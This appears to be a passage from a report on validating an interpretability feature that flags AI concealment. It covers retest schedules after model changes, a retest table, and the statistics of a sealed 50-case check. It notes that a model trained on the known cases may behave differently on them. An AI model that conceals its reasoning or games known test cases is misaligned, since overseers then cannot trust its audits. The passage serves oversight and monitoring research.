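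Publishing these records would also give outside reviewers specific claims to check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* already examines how verifiable such cards are.

Permission to rely on the feature should lapse when the model or its setting changes. Updates can come less than ten weeks apart. Anthropic published the Mythos 5.1 card on September 1 and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9.

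| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Monitoring software | Whether it reproduces stored activations, and the known cases |
| Prompt template or system instructions | False alarms and known cases |
| New setting, such as coding | The base rate, false alarms, near misses and known cases |
| Further finetuning | How well the dictionary fits, the threshold, known cases of every kind, and any causal claim |
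| Training from new random weights | Everything, starting with a new search |

Causal claims about a feature need retesting even after finetuning. In its work on Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training.

The quickest useful retest is to run the feature on a sealed set of about 50 known cases for each kind of concealment. If its sensitivity is still 82%, it should flag about 41 of them, and would flag 34 or fewer only about 1% of the time. A result that low is a good reason to stop using the feature until someone finds the cause. This test would almost always detect a fall in sensitivity to 50%, but would miss a fall to 70% more than half the time, so a claim that concealment is absent needs a larger set. The developer also has to keep these cases out of the training data, since a model trained on them may behave differently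 on them than on other cases. Until the retest is finished, auditors can use the feature only to find leads to investigate.
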